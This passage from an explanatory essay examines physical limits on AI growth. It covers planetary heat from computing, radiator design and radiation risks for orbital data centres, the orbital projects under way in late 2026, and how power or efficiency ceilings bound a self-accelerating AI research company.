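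The Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre, as much as a perfect radiator at 255 kelvin. Radiation is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, so one degree of warming would by itself increase it by 4 × 240/255, or 3.8 watts per square metre. The actual increase is smaller, partly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. Climate scientists' central estimate is about 1.2 watts per square metre. Warming the whole planet by one degree therefore takes about 600 terawatts of extra heat, or 30 times the world's present energy use.

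How much computing that allows depends on where the electricity comes from. A fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, and a fusion plant with steam turbines would probably do about as well, so each watt for the chips would add about three watts of heat to the planet. A solar panel adds heat only if it absorbs more sunlight than the ground it covers, which would have absorbed most of that light anyway.

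| Source of electricity | New heat per watt of electricity | Electricity for one degree of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Fission or fusion | 3 W | 200 TW |
| Solar panels on bright desert | 1.1 W | 530 TW |
| Solar panels on dark ground | about 0 W | Heat sets no limit |

The desert row assumes that sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel 10%. The panel absorbs an extra 25% of the light and turns 22% into electricity.

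In early 2025 AI used roughly 6.5 gigawatts. On nuclear energy, its power use could grow about 30,000-fold, or 4.5 orders of magnitude, before the heat warmed the planet by one degree. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill calculate 5.5 orders of magnitude before rounding, so a limit of one degree of warming would lower their estimate by only about one order of magnitude.

### Radiators in orbit

A data centre in orbit would not warm the Earth, but it has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it can only radiate heat. Each square metre of a surface at temperature T emits εσT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8 and ε, the emissivity, is about 0.92 for a good coating. At 330 kelvin (57 °C), that is 620 watts per square metre on each side, or 1.24 kilowatts per square metre of panel if both sides radiate.

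| Radiator temperature | Heat lost per square metre of panel | Panel area for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.58 kW | 1.7 km² |
| 27 °C | 0.85 kW | 1.2 km² |
| 57 °C | 1.24 kW | 0.8 km² |
| 127 °C | 2.67 kW | 0.4 km² |

A hotter radiator can be smaller, but it can't be hotter than the chips it cools. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) explains that the temperature also drops at every stage between the chip and the radiator. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the practical maximum for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C, because GPUs start to throttle at about 84 °C. The table also leaves out heat from outside. Direct sunlight delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, more than the panel at 57 °C can radiate, so the panels have to stay edge-on to the Sun.

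SpaceX's design fits these numbers. Its first computing satellite, AI1, will use 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at its peak, according to SpaceX's *Starmind* page. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the radiators' area as 110 square metres. To shed all the heat, the radiators would have to be at about 47 °C at average power and 65 °C at peak power. The first temperature is realistic, but the second is above Forethought's range, so AI1 might be able to run at full power only briefly. Quartz reports that the satellite has spare pumping loops and shields against tiny meteoroids, which could puncture the radiators.

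The weight of the radiators matters more than their area because they have to be launched. Those on the International Space Station shed only about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding a gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of them. Forethought estimates that lighter, warmer panels could shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to 5,700 tonnes. Cooling would then cost less than it does on Earth, but nobody has flown such panels at the scale a data centre needs.

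*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the backs of the solar panels, so that the panels also radiate the heat away without pumps. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes running cooling water through an aluminium casing a few centimetres thick, which also shields the electronics from radiation.

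SpaceX expects 70 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite. At that rate, satellites that used the Sun's entire output would weigh about 5 × 10^24 kilograms, nearly as much as the Earth. Builders would have to take a planet apart or make satellites far lighter, so the last 9 orders of magnitude are the least relevant to any forecast.

### Orbital data centres in late 2026

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million of these satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the plan, partly because of the risk of collisions. A million satellites like AI1 would provide 120 gigawatts, which is about seven times the capacity of the AI data centres that the IEA tracked,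 or less than one order of magnitude more.

So far, only small experiments are in orbit.

| Project | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | First computing satellite expected in 2027 |
| Google | Test satellite with four AI chips, launched in October |
| Starcloud | Test satellite with one H100, launched in 2025 |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation, China | 12 satellites, which have run a language model |
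| Cowboy Space | Test satellite for beaming power, launched in October; first flight of its data-centre rocket planned for 2028 |

Newcomer's *The New Space Race* describes Google's satellite, which will send simple requests to the company's Gemini model while researchers monitor how the chips perform. Cowboy Space wants to turn the upper stage of each rocket into a one-megawatt data centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cowboy Space unveils Big Iron orbital AI data center rocket* (2026). Starcloud raised $250 million in August, but Dina notes in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (2026) that the company may struggle to book launches once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

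Launch prices are the main obstacle to orbital data centres. Forethought estimates that they would cost about as much as data centres on Earth if launches cost $100 per kilogram, down from about $1,500 today. Scientific American reports that independent experts warn orbital data centres could do more environmental harm than those on the ground.

Radiation can damage a chip permanently or flip individual bits. The dose in orbit is about a thousand times the dose on the ground, but both risks look manageable in the few tests so far. In NASA studies that the tether paper cites, ordinary GPUs survived more than five years' worth of radiation without permanent failure, although they sometimes needed a restart. Google's AI chips survived about 20 times the dose they would receive behind shielding in five years.

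Error-correcting codes can repair most flipped bits in memory, but they need about an eighth more storage. Forethought estimates that each GPU in orbit would still have 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per year. That is 2 to 20 times the rate of silent errors that Lei and colleagues found on the ground, but the codes usually detect the memory errors they can't repair. The codes don't cover miscalculations, so satellites would still need to repeat or check some calculations.

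On 1 December Nvidia presented Kyber Galaxy, a rack of 72 GPUs for SpaceX's satellites. Wall (2026) reports in *The heart of Starmind* that the rack tolerates radiation better than ordinary racks and can recover from flipped bits.

Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, which compounds to 38% over a satellite's five-year life. It takes this rate from the Llama 3 training run and treats every GPU failure as permanent, so the real loss could be lower unless space causes new kinds of damage.

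The links between satellites are also far too slow for the constant exchange of gradients in a large training run. Orbital data centres would suit work that splits into separate requests. A self-improving company could run extra AI researchers in orbit but would still have to train its large models on the ground.

### Does limited power rule out infinite growth?

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that a fixed power supply makes infinite progress impossible, but only under an extra condition.

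They first show under what condition growth becomes infinite by a fixed date. Let I be an AI system's capability and I₀ its starting value. If capability always grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite within a time of I₀^(1−p)/(a(p−1)). The accelerating company in the opening example has a p of about 1.42. If we measure time in years and set the company's initial efficiency to 1, a is about 0.6, and the formula gives the same four years as before.

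The paper then adds physical limits. By Landauer's limit, a computer with a given power supply can erase only so many bits per second, and memory and data links also set limits. The growth rate therefore can't exceed Φ(I) × φ, where Φ(I) is how much a system of capability I gains from each unit of processing and φ depends on how much processing the hardware can do.

Whether this prevents infinite growth depends on how much processing each doubling of capability takes:

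- If Φ(I) = I, every doubling takes the same amount. Infinitely many doublings take an infinite amount of processing, which limited power can't supply by any date.
- If Φ(I) = I², every doubling takes half as much as the one before. Starting from a capability of 1, the doublings take 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. Even a small, constant power supply can provide that.

Jafari and colleagues call the requirement that this total be infinite the Osgood condition. The accelerating company does not meet this condition, because each of its doublings takes 25% less processing than the last. Its chips and power are fixed, yet in the simple model its efficiency becomes infinite. A cap on power limits how many operations the company can do, but not how much each one achieves.

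The theorem is correct, but it leaves the important question open, because nobody knows what form Φ takes for AI research. The paper's measure of capability also rules out infinite growth by definition. It tracks how far a model's errors on a fixed set of tests have fallen towards the lowest possible level, and a model that reaches that level can't improve its score.

### How large a jump a ceiling allows

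Effective compute can't become infinite on a fixed stock of chips, because every task needs at least some computation. But a ceiling affects an accelerating process only near the end. The opening example's company would reach different software ceilings at these times:

| Highest possible gain in efficiency | Doublings needed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 5 | 36.6 months |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 45.3 months |
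| 100,000 times | 17 | 47.6 months |
| 10^13 times | 43 | About nine minutes short of 48 months |

If the estimate of 13 orders of magnitude were 8 orders too high, the company would reach the ceiling less than two weeks earlier. It would still have become 100,000 times as efficient, compared with the 700-fold saving that developers achieved for GPT-2 in about seven years.

The last row can't happen in practice, because the final doubling would take three minutes. If we assume, more realistically, that no doubling can take less than a month, the first nine doublings take 44 months and the other 34 take a month each. The company then needs six and a half years to gain 13 orders of magnitude.

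Progress would probably slow down long before that, as good ideas became harder to find. Suppose that after ten doublings, each new one takes three times as much work as the last, instead of one and a half times. The company would become about 1,000 times as efficient in under four years, but would manage only seven more doublings in the next five. It would then be about 130,000 times as efficient as at the start, but still nearly 8 orders of magnitude below the ceiling.
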